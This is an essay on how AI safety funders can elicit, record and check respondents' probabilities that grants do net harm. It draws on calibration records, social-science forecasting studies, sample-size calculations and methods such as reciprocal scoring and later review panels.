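Suppose two respondents both put the probability that a grant is net harmful at 50%, and the possible harm and benefit are one unit each. Both therefore give the grant an expected effect of zero. The first has studied the grant at length and expects another month of research to move their answer to 48% or 52%, with equal probability. The second has thought about it for ten minutes and expects to move to 20% or 80%, also with equal probability. If the fund waits for the research and makes the grant only if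 the probability of harm falls, its average gain is 0.02 units by the first respondent's estimate and 0.3 units, fifteen times as much, by the second's.

The answers also have to be consistent. A respondent who says 30% today but expects to say between 40% and 60% after more study should raise today's figure, because a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

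A small sure benefit helps to identify people who have no single figure in mind. Suppose that the grant would also certainly do 0.05 units of good in some unrelated way. Anyone who believes the probability of harm is 50% should now favour the grant, because its expected effect has risen from zero to +0.05. For someone with a range of 30% to 60%, the expected effect now runs from −0.15 to +0.45, so they still can't tell whether it is positive. The sure benefit would have to exceed 0.2 to make the expected effect positive across their whole range. If a respondent says "50%" but still can't tell the sign after the sure benefit is added, the fund should ask whether they meant a range.

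Lewis and Greaves disagree about people who have studied a question for a long time, still see strong reasons on both sides and expect no further progress. Lewis would treat them as roughly indifferent, as in simple cluelessness. Greaves thinks long study doesn't make different kinds of arguments symmetrical, so these people don't have to say 50%. A fund can record the range, the reasons for each end and the fact that more study probably won't help, without settling this disagreement.

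### Leaving room for surprises

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) shows how someone can allow for mechanisms they can't name. Its main example is a story about a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more than before. In the paper's numerical version, the governor expected a result of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but got −5.

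An ordinary calculation has no place for breeding if the governor has never thought of it. Halpern and colleagues add two numbers: ξ, the probability that an action will lead to something the agent's present beliefs cannot explain, and *v*\*, the agent's best guess at the value of what follows. For a single decision, their formula reduces to

value = ξ × *v*\* + (1 − ξ) × value according to the known mechanisms.

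If the governor had expected a surprise to be worth −5, and had expected doing nothing to bring no surprise, the bounty would have looked worse than doing nothing if ξ was above 25%. He could have concluded this without foreseeing that people would breed snakes for the bounty.

A respondent can do the same for a grant. Suppose the listed mechanisms give an expected effect of +0.4 and there is a 30% chance that something unlisted will determine the result. The grant is still worth making unless the unlisted effects average worse than −0.93. Someone persuaded by DiGiovanni would say that no single value of *v*\* is justified. They can give a range instead. A range from −2 to +2 gives a total expected effect between −0.32 and +0.88. The record then shows that the listed mechanisms have a positive expected effect, but the sign of the total depends on the value assigned to unlisted effects.

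In the paper's formula, *v*\* is the value of encountering something that overturns the agent's beliefs, including the chance to act better afterwards, as the governor could by withdrawing the bounty. But a safety grant may do harm that nobody ever notices, so the fund should instead ask for the size of the unlisted effect, whether or not anyone would discover it, and use that in place of *v*\*.

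Respondents will find ξ hard to estimate from scratch. A fund can help by rereading the write-ups of twenty old grants and counting how often the most important known result came through a route the write-up didn't mention. If that happened six times, 30% is a reasonable starting point for a similar grant. The figure should probably be higher for a grant unlike anything the fund has tried, such as its first campaign for a law.

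### The record

These questions follow the model question and use its definition of risk.

> 1. Have you read the proposal and considered both how it could raise the risk and how it could lower it? If not, write "not assessed" and stop here.
> 2. What is the probability that the grant raises the risk? ___%
>    If no single figure seems better to you than the others, give the lowest and highest you could defend, with your main reason for each. ___% to ___%
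> 3. If you spent another month on question 2, what would your answer be? Give a range that you are 80% sure would contain it. ___% to ___%
> 4. What is the probability that the grant's largest effect on the risk will come through a mechanism nobody has listed? ___%
>    On average, would you expect such an effect to raise or lower the risk, and by how much? If you cannot say, write "cannot say".

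The fund should accept a single figure, however fragile, from anyone willing to use it for a decision. It should accept a range when the respondent can defend both ends and doesn't favour any part of it. It should record "no view" when the respondent has considered specific reasons on both sides and still can't defend anything narrower than almost the whole scale.

| The respondent's position | What to record | What the fund can do |
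|---|---|---|
| Has not studied the grant | "Not assessed" | Brief them or leave them out |
| Finds the arguments evenly balanced after long study | 50%, with narrow limits for future answers | Decide on cost or other grounds |
| Has a best guess that might easily change | The figure, with wide limits for future answers | Consider paying for research first |
| Sees reasons on both sides and favours no figure | The range, with a reason for each end | Check whether it includes the break-even probability |
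| Cannot defend any useful range | "No view", with the reasons | Report it beside the combined figure |

The most damaging mistake is to count "no view" as 50% when combining answers. In the licensing session, the break-even probability was 25%. The first answers were 10%, 15%, 20% and 35%, plus 60% from the lawyer. Suppose the lawyer had written "no view" instead. The mean of the other four answers is 20%, which favours the grant. If an assistant enters 50% for the lawyer, who gave no figure, the mean rises to 26% and the fund refuses the grant.

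If the lawyer had instead given a range of 30% to 60%, the mean would run from 22% to 28%. The fund should report that range and say that it includes the break-even point of 25%. Reporting only the midpoint, which is also 25%, would wrongly suggest that the group finds the grant evenly balanced.

When the sign is undetermined, the fund doesn't have to refuse the grant. Under Mogensen's maximality rule, making the grant and refusing it are both permissible, so the fund can decide on other grounds, such as which choice is easier to reverse. A fund that requires a clearly positive sign for every grant has a policy of inaction, whose effects are no easier to foresee than those of the grants.

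Such a policy can also give up a sure gain. Mogensen describes a pair of bets, devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, that can be restated as grants. Suppose one grant supports central control of AI. It does 15 units of good if loss of control is the greater danger and 10 units of harm if concentration of power is. A second grant supports wider access, and does 10 units of harm in the first case and 15 units of good in the second. If a respondent gives a range of 30% to 70% for each danger being the greater one, the expected effect of each grant runs from −2.5 to +7.5, so the respondent can't tell the sign of either. The maximality rule allows the fund to refuse both, but together the two grants do 5 units of good whichever danger is greater. Real grants rarely offset each other this neatly, but when two proposals are undetermined because of the same disputed question, the fund should ask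 its respondents about the pair before it refuses either.

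## What track records show about calibration

A fund can check how far to trust its respondents' probabilities of harm by counting how many of the grants they rated about 10% likely to do harm actually did. Nobody appears to have published such a count for AI safety work, or even a small set of net-harm probabilities with their outcomes.

The Long-Term Future Fund was well placed to check its judgments of harm against outcomes. Linch admitted in 2023 that the fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants, but said it was working on the problem. Its managers have since decided to close it, and they don't seem to have published a list of its worst grants. Even with such a list, nobody could check the reviewers' calibration, because they gave scores rather than probabilities, and a score of +3 can't be compared with a frequency of harm.

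The closest evidence on calibration comes from forecasts of outcomes that were later observed, such as whether a grantee reached a milestone or what a randomised experiment found. How well this evidence applies to estimates of net harm depends on the kind of mistake a fund is worried about.

### Wrong signs, overstated benefits and probabilities near zero

A respondent may get the sign of a grant's effect wrong, expecting it to help when it does harm. They may get the sign right but greatly overestimate the benefit. Or they may give harm too low a probability, for example by saying 2% for a type of grant that does harm 15% of the time. A single wrong sign is weak evidence of poor calibration, because if someone expects grants to help but gives each a 20% chance of harm, about one in five should do harm. Wrong signs count against a respondent when they occur more often than the stated probabilities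 imply.

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave strangers "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money and recorded how many the strangers returned. Economists who predicted the results got the sign of the money's effect wrong.

| Money in the wallet | Predicted return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
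| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists expected that putting $94 in a wallet would lower the return rate by 3 percentage points compared with an empty wallet, but it raised the rate by 27 points. Their prediction for the $94 wallets was exactly right, but they overestimated the return rate for empty wallets by 30 points.

The same thing can happen with a safety grant. A respondent may correctly predict what companies will do after a team publishes a method for detecting deception, but misjudge what the companies would have done without it. The researchers in the wallet experiment could observe both cases, but a fund observes only the case in which it made the grant, so it could record this prediction as a success.

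An overstated benefit can also make the probability of harm too low. Suppose a respondent's beliefs about a grant follow a normal distribution with a mean of +2 units and a standard deviation of 2, which implies a 16% chance of harm. If a realistic mean is +1 and the standard deviation is still 2, the chance of harm is 31%. But if a realistic standard deviation is also half as large, the chance is still 16%. Evidence that people overestimate benefits therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that they underestimate the probability of harm.

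### Grantmakers' predictions about their own grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has the largest published record of any funder close to AI safety. It asks staff who recommend a grant to make predictions about it, though they may decline. Each prediction has a claim, a probability and a deadline, and staff later mark it true, false or not assessed.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had marked 743 of those as true or false. He sorted the 743 into ten bins by stated probability and compared each bin's average probability with the share that came true. Staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were most confident. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although that bin held just eight predictions.

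The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap, across bins, between the probabilities people gave and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how much the frequency of events varies between bins, so it is higher when people can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were, and was about 0.25 here because about half of them happened. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037, so the calibration error was about 0.004, or a typical gap of six or seven percentage points.

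Resolution matters more than calibration for choosing between grants. If 20% of a fund's grants do harm, a respondent who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the fund avoid the harmful ones. Prieto thinks better resolution would take more research on each question, since staff produced most of their predictions in seconds or minutes.

The lowest bin is the most relevant to probabilities of harm near zero. Staff gave those events an average probability of 6%, and 12% of them happened. If grantmakers underestimate harm by the same factor, doubling their smallest estimates would correct for it. But the gap could be due to chance. Prieto writes that every bin except the highest held at least 40 predictions. With exactly 40 predictions and a true probability of 6%, five or more events would happen about 9% of the time. After a reader pointed out that small gaps in several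 outer bins all suggested overconfidence, Prieto fitted a straight line through the ten points. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and a lower slope would mean overconfidence. The 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, so staff were probably somewhat overconfident overall.

These predictions cannot reveal that a grant expected to help did harm. One was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. That could come true even if the grantee were a campaign group that expanded and then turned a political party against AI regulation. Another was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. This is closer to a judgement of value, but an expert who shared the investigator's mistaken view of the grant would confirm it. Some predictions include a quantity, such as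 more than 20 new corporate commitments to stop using eggs from caged hens. Those can show that staff overestimated a grantee's output, but not whether the output did any good.

The scoring also makes the record less reliable. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and could have been generous to themselves without realising it. About 45% of the predictions that were due had no true or false score. If staff were slower to follow up grants that had gone badly, the missing results would be worse than the recorded ones. About half of all the predictions looked no more than two years ahead, a much shorter period than in the model question, which runs to 2036.

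The funder's page on this practice, *Internal Forecasts*, refers readers to the 2022 post for a review of accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) covers forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had answers. The questions were about progress in AI, and someone can predict that progress well but be wrong about whether a particular grant speeds it up.

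### Predicting the effects of experiments

Experiments come closer to the question a fund needs answered, because they compare what happens with an intervention to what happens without it. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, calls forecasts of this difference "impact" forecasts and predictions of what the world will look like "state" forecasts. It notes that most forecasting research is about state forecasts.

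The largest body of impact forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned studies and other people predict the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. Of these projects, 66 had results. On average, people expected larger effects than the studies found, but studies with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual ones. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists also overestimated how well behavioural interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

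DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics forecast more accurately than other people, but expertise in the field of a study did not help. Forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate. These results are evidence against giving more weight to specialists or to the respondents who sound most certain. The platform's team recommends averaging several people's forecasts, shrinking the average towards a realistic benchmark and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. A fund can average forecasts straight away, but it has no benchmark for the average effect of a safety grant and no record of past accuracy to base weights on.

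An earlier experiment gives stronger support for averaging. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 kinds of payment and encouragement would affect people's effort on a simple task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts were more accurate than non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the treatments.

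Experts can also fail to tell which interventions will work best. A 2021 "megastudy" by Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Outside judges could not predict which would be the most effective. This was a failure to rank the programmes by the size of their effects, and a judge could get the whole order wrong but still be right to expect every programme to help.

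The third item of the model question asks how likely it is that another grant would have done more good, which also requires a ranking. Evans and colleagues tested that kind of judgement in a review of 104 papers, with more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. They checked how often people's forecasts favoured the better of two policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome. Some ways of combining the forecasts did better than guessing, which is modestly encouraging for a fund that wants to compare two applications. But the better of two policies can still be harmful, so a good record on pairs doesn't show that someone can recognise harm.

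The time horizon is another difference. David Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger (2024) asked 511 people to predict short-run and long-run effects in seven randomised trials with at least five years of follow-up. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people. The participants made 25,980 forecasts, but seven trials are too few to estimate how often people get a long-run sign wrong. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* covers a longer period, with predictions of development trials' effects from 1 to 20 years ahead. Those predictions are statistical, so they test how predictable the effects are rather than how well people judge them.

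### Studies that come close to scoring a sign

In the newest large study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models the registered plans of economics studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked them to predict results that appeared after the models' knowledge cut-off dates. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, which puts exam scores and gym visits on one scale.

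The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models also gave ranges for the effect sizes that should have contained the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models were fairly well calibrated, with ranges that contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. The oldest model's ranges contained it only 65.3% of the time.

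Vivalt does not report how often the models predicted the wrong sign. When she defined every outcome so that a positive effect was good, few results or predictions were negative, which makes sign accuracy easy to overstate. If only 10% of interventions do harm, someone who always predicts a benefit gets the sign right 90% of the time but never identifies a harmful intervention.

Her data could still provide a test, because each range implies a probability of harm. Suppose a model predicts an effect of +0.05, with a 10th percentile of −0.02 and a 90th percentile of +0.12. If the distribution is normal, the implied probability of a negative result is about 18%. Anyone with the data could collect all the predictions that imply a probability between 15% and 20% and count how many results were negative. They would have to allow for noise in the experiments. If a helpful intervention has a true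 effect of +0.02 and the study's standard error is 0.03, the measured effect will be negative about a quarter of the time.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calculates the probability that each published finding will replicate, meaning that a new study gets a statistically significant result with the same sign as the original. It scores these probabilities against actual replications in economics, psychology and social science, using the Brier score among other measures. It concludes that the calculation is a cheap alternative to prediction markets, in which scientists bet on which findings will replicate. But a replication counts as a failure whether the effect has the opposite sign or has the same sign but is too small to be significant. A forecaster who expects many failures may therefore be good at spotting exaggerated effects but poor at spotting reversed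 ones.

In *How Often Should We Believe Positive Results?*, Vivalt and Coville collected expectations about development programmes from 125 experts. They used these to estimate separately how often studies get an effect's sign wrong and how often they exaggerate its size, and judged the large majority of the studies generally credible. Because they used the experts' expectations to assess the studies, their results don't show whether the experts were calibrated about signs.

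Even a good record of predicting whether experimental effects are positive or negative would carry over only partly to safety grants. Researchers usually test interventions that they expect to help, over a few months or years, on an outcome chosen in advance. A trial of a tutoring programme measures exam scores, not any harm the programme does elsewhere. The main worries about safety grants concern such unmeasured harms, as when a successful test for dangerous capabilities also shows companies where to invest.

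### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a fund overcomes all this and learns the sign of each grant's effect. It has given a group of grants a 10% probability of harm and wants to know whether the true rate is 20%. Statisticians usually plan such a test so that it raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *p*₀ is the stated rate and *p*₁ the true one, the number of cases the fund needs is about

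*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

If a forecaster gives each grant a 10% chance of being net harmful but the true rate is 20%, detecting the error takes about 85 grants. This comes from (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1², where 1.96 sets a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detection.

If a fund's 10% estimate were right, a group of that size would include eight or nine harmful grants on average, and 14 or more only a few times in a hundred. If the true rate were 20%, the average would be 17, and the group would include at least 14 about four times in five.

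| Stated probability of harm | True rate of harm | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 185 |
| 10% | 15% | 316 |
| 10% | 20% | 85 |
| 10% | 30% | 24 |
| 20% | 30% | 137 |
| 40% | 50% | 191 |

Small samples reveal only very large calibration errors. Most funders will never have 85 comparable grants that are known to have either helped or done harm overall. A fund that determines this for five such grants a year would need 17 years to reach 85, and by then most of the original respondents would probably have left.

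A fund can learn very little from ten resolved grants about whether the true rate of harm is double its forecast. Suppose it gave each grant a 10% chance of being net harmful, and at most one was. That would happen 74% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 38% of the time if it were 20%. Someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the rate is 20%.

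A fund can learn more from its cases by adding up the stated probabilities across grants with different risks. If it put the probability of harm at 5% for 30 grants, 10% for another 30 and 20% for 25, it should expect 9.5 of the 85 grants to be harmful and can compare that with the number it finds. This comparison shows whether respondents underestimate harm overall, but it can hide errors that cancel out, such as estimates that are too low for policy campaigns and too high for technical research.

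The calculation also assumes that the grants are independent. If every pair of grants has a correlation of 0.05, a fund can never learn more from its record than it would from 20 independent grants, however many it makes. To learn as much as it would from 85 independent grants, it would need a correlation below about 0.012, which is unlikely when the same worldview guides all its grants.

The published studies have the same problem, so the number of separate projects matters more than the number of forecasts. Vivalt's 1,459 questions come from 36 papers, and a model that misinterprets one experiment may get all of that experiment's outcomes wrong. Her main results for errors and coverage give each paper equal weight, so a paper with hundreds of questions doesn't dominate them.

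More cases also don't help if the fund fails to recognise harm. Suppose 20% of its grants do harm, but reviewers notice only half of the harmful ones and count the other half as successes. The measured harm rate will be 10%, and respondents who said 10% will look well calibrated. Reviewers are most likely to miss harm that happens in an unexpected way, which is also the kind respondents are most likely to have left out of their estimates. A fund that checks its record should therefore have someone who didn't recommend the grants look for harm, and should ask people outside the fund what damage they saw. For most grants it will still need a substitute for the observed outcome.

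### Whether calibration training helps

Since funds can't learn from the outcomes of their own judgements of harm, they might train respondents on questions whose answers can be checked quickly. In calibration training, people answer such questions, say how confident they are and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, commissioned a simple online application for this training. A fund would still need to know whether people who become better calibrated on these questions also give better probabilities of net harm.

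Training seems most likely to help with probabilities that are too close to zero. Prieto cites his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's view that people can probably become well calibrated through reflection and training, just by being aware of the limits of their knowledge, but need information about the topic to improve their resolution. A respondent who has seen their "almost certain" answers turn out wrong 30% of the time may stop giving a 1% chance of harm to grants they like, and that habit could carry over to any subject.

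DellaVigna and Vivalt provide some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, enough for the researchers to identify a group of "superforecasters". A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was also more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general were not. The panel's members may have been more careful or more able from the start, so these results don't show that practice improves accuracy.

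Other evidence suggests that calibration training carries over poorly to new subjects. The programme that Koriat and colleagues described helped only on questions similar in content to those used in training. Experience did not improve calibration among the lawyers Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues studied, though lawyers see how their own cases end and so get far more feedback than grantmakers do.

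Most calibration training has people answer factual questions or predict events. Judging whether a grant is harmful requires predicting both what will happen with it and what would happen without it, and training on events gives no practice at the second. The economists in the wallet experiment could have been perfectly calibrated about who would win an election and still have misjudged how many people return an empty wallet. Open Philanthropy's review of old long-range forecasts, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), raised a similar doubt. It found it hard to tell how comparable those forecasts were to the ones Open Philanthropy makes for grants, partly because the types of forecast and the training differed. It also found that many of them were too imprecise to judge at all.

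Training on the wrong mix of questions could make answers worse. About half of the events in Prieto's sample happened, so overconfident staff could improve by moving their answers towards 50%. Multiplying each answer's distance from 50% by 0.88, a slope near the middle of the interval he estimated, would turn 5% into about 10%. If a fund taught its respondents to correct their answers about harm in the same way, and only 3% of the grants they rated at 5% did harm, their error would grow from 2 percentage points to 7. Respondents can learn from event questions that they tend to be overconfident, but not what rate of harm to move their answers towards.

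A fund could test for transfer more directly with experiments whose results haven't come out yet, using Vivalt's method of matching registered plans with later results. Respondents, only some of whom had received calibration training, would read a plan and give the probability that the programme makes a named outcome worse. The fund should choose outcomes where harm is a serious possibility, such as whether an AI tutor leaves pupils less able to work alone, because if almost no results were negative, people could score well by always expecting a benefit. It would need dozens of separate studies for the reasons above, so several funds would probably have to share the work.

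If the trained group did better, a fund would have evidence that training improves judgements about the sign of an effect, at least for measured outcomes over a year or two. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable for a fund to offer the training because it is cheap and may discourage careless answers of 1%. But the fund shouldn't give a respondent's probability of harm more weight just because they scored well on the training questions.

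## Scoring judgments whose outcome is never observed

The Brier score compares a stated probability with what happened. A fund that pays for a licensing campaign can't observe what would have happened without the campaign, so it never learns whether the campaign did net harm. The model question adds a long delay, because it asks about the risk of disasters up to 2100. Respondents therefore get no feedback on their answers, whether they write 5% without thinking or spend a week on the question.

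When a fund can't observe whether an intervention was net harmful, it can instead score forecasts of an event it can observe. It can also score answers by how well they match a later panel's verdict or other forecasters' answers, or by how much more common they are than forecasters predicted. Each method can give people a reason to take care, but can also reward a wrong answer.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event that respondents agree in advance would be more likely if the intervention were doing harm. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose clusters of such early signs for dangers that may take decades to arrive. They want signs that correlate strongly with the eventual outcome but weakly with each other, so that each adds information.

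For the licensing campaign, a signpost might be that every committee member from one party votes against the bill. Suppose the respondents put the probability that the campaign is net harmful at 26%, and the chance of this vote at 70% if it is and 20% if it isn't. Their probability of harm should then rise to 55% if the vote happens and fall to 12% if it doesn't.

Some signposts are much more informative than others. To compare them, Karger and colleagues divide the gap between the average forecasts with and without the event by the typical spread of opinion in each case. In the licensing session, the respondents put the probability of harm at about 80% if licensing became partisan and 5% if it didn't. If their answers had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both cases, the ratio would be 75/5, or 15. For a signpost such as whether the bill gets a hearing this year, the two averages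 might be only 25% and 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, for a ratio of 0.33. A high ratio means that respondents agree the event matters, though they could all be wrong about that.

The fund can score forecasts of the committee vote, but it can't score the 70% and 20% that connect the vote to net harm. Someone could predict every vote correctly and still misjudge what a party-line vote means for later bills. The campaigners could also make the vote misleading by winning over one member of the hostile party, so that it isn't a party-line vote even though the rest of that party turns against AI regulation for good.

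There is some evidence on whether accuracy about near events shows whose long-run judgments to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about threats to humanity from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and participants' estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The questions covered topics such as hydrogen prices and AI test scores, so signposts chosen well for a particular grant might be more informative. Still, a fund shouldn't assume that the person who forecasts votes most accurately is also the best judge of harm.

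### A later panel

A fund can also name a panel now, ask it to judge the grant in 2032, and score respondents by how close they came to its verdict. By then the panel would know whether the bill passed, who voted for it and how the companies reacted. Karger and colleagues suggest a similar review for policies, in which each team of forecasters looks back at what it and the other team got right and wrong.

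The panel still wouldn't know what would have happened without the campaign, just as people disagree about what would have happened without RLHF. Its members may also judge a failure more foreseeable than it was, because they know how things turned out.

A yes-or-no verdict distorts the answers too. Suppose the panel recognises only half of harmful grants and wrongly condemns 5% of the others. A respondent who believes a grant has a 20% chance of doing harm should expect the panel to call it harmful with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%, so answering 14% gives the best expected score. The fund could correct for this if it knew how often the panel made each mistake, but it has no way to find out.

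Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses a way to settle bets on distant events without waiting decades. To predict whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100, people today would bet on a prediction market's estimate five years from now, people then would bet on the next market's estimate, and so on until someone measures both economies. Nobody ever measures whether a safety intervention was net harmful, so a chain of panels judging that question would only predict later panels' estimates.

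A later panel is still useful for large grants, because it can find harms that nobody had listed. The fund should pay the members in advance, since it may no longer exist in 2032, and include several people it has never funded. It should also give the panel the original proposal and the routes to harm that respondents wrote down, and ask for a probability rather than a yes or no.

### Reciprocal scoring

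Reciprocal scoring gives feedback within days. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams that don't communicate and pay each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers doesn't guarantee careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same one of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the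 modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, they can win only by doing it too.

That second condition is doubtful for safety work. Clifton and the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk knew the same arguments about cluelessness but reached very different conclusions.

Private information is another weak point, because a forecaster may leave something important out of their answer if the other team probably doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding the information, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, while a team of five will miss it 59% of the time. In a small fund, the former aide who remembers the campaign group's one-sided advertisements would often score better by ignoring them. To address laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest making everyone contribute visibly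 to their team's discussion and keeping the teams anonymous.

### Two studies of the method

In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate than scoring on outcomes. In June 2021 they recruited people online to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups, and five people in each group could win $100. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

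| Group | People | Basis for the prizes | Error of the central forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Outcome scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

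The errors are group medians, expressed in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower numbers are more accurate. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring on the central forecasts (*p* = 0.40), which were the main measure. It did slightly but significantly worse across all five percentiles (*p* = 0.03). Both groups were more accurate than the control group on both measures.

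This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the superforecasters whose answers set the target were competing to predict real outcomes, an incentive that nobody on either team has on a question about net harm.

In the second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, first without a change of policy and then under 11 policies and two bundles of policies. The estimated effect of each policy was the difference between the forecasts. Forecasters had to assume that the government acted immediately. Otherwise they might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate because governments are more likely to impose one when a pandemic is severe.

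The teams worked for two weeks and ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean the same order. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to help the most, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to help the least. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

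Agreement between the teams shows that the method gives stable answers, but those answers could still be wrong. Some later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings would do little, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the single policy the forecasters favoured most. According to Astral Codex Ten, even a closer match with the research wouldn't have been very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the best paper and repeated its results. The study also didn't test whether forecasters can recognise a harmful policy, because their median forecasts for 2020 showed every option saving lives.

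Other researchers have used similar methods to find skilled forecasters. The Telling the Future post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* introduces a test of forecasting skill from the Forecasting Research Institute. It reports that scoring people on how well they predict the crowd identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on results. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* describes a method that identifies talented forecasters before any event has happened, by how similar their forecasts are to their peers'. These methods work when the crowd is roughly right, but they will favour people who share the crowd's mistake if it is badly wrong.

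### A panel that is too optimistic

The forecasters in the COVID-19 study shared a mistake. Their median prediction for American deaths from the disease in 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who had predicted 317,000 would have been much more accurate, but would have lost prize money for being so far from the other team's predictions.

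The same could happen with safety grants if, for example, 20% of a certain kind do net harm but nearly everyone on both teams says 5%.

| Answer | Expected Brier score, if anyone could observe the harm | Squared distance from the other team's median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.0225 |

Lower scores are better in both columns, so the accurate answer would do better under outcome scoring, but the optimistic one does better under reciprocal scoring. The two teams would agree almost perfectly, which a board could easily mistake for confirmation.

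A respondent who notices the bias has a reason to hide their own view. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and report a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. A forecaster who believes 30%, expects others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth will report 15%. The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, in which case a forecaster's own estimate matches the answer they expect from others and they don't need to adjust their answer.

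Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They considered this a worse problem for policy effects than for ordinary forecasts, because nobody can find out what an untried policy would have done. They noted that the method depends on the teams not knowing each other's starting opinions. Safety grantmakers mostly know what their colleagues think, so they could predict the answers of a panel of colleagues without studying the grant.

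A panel of superforecasters with no stake in safety work would remove that problem but might share other errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. If the institute had paid people to match the superforecasters, someone who said 50% would have lost money. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that nobody had tested whether the same selection and training work for rare disasters.

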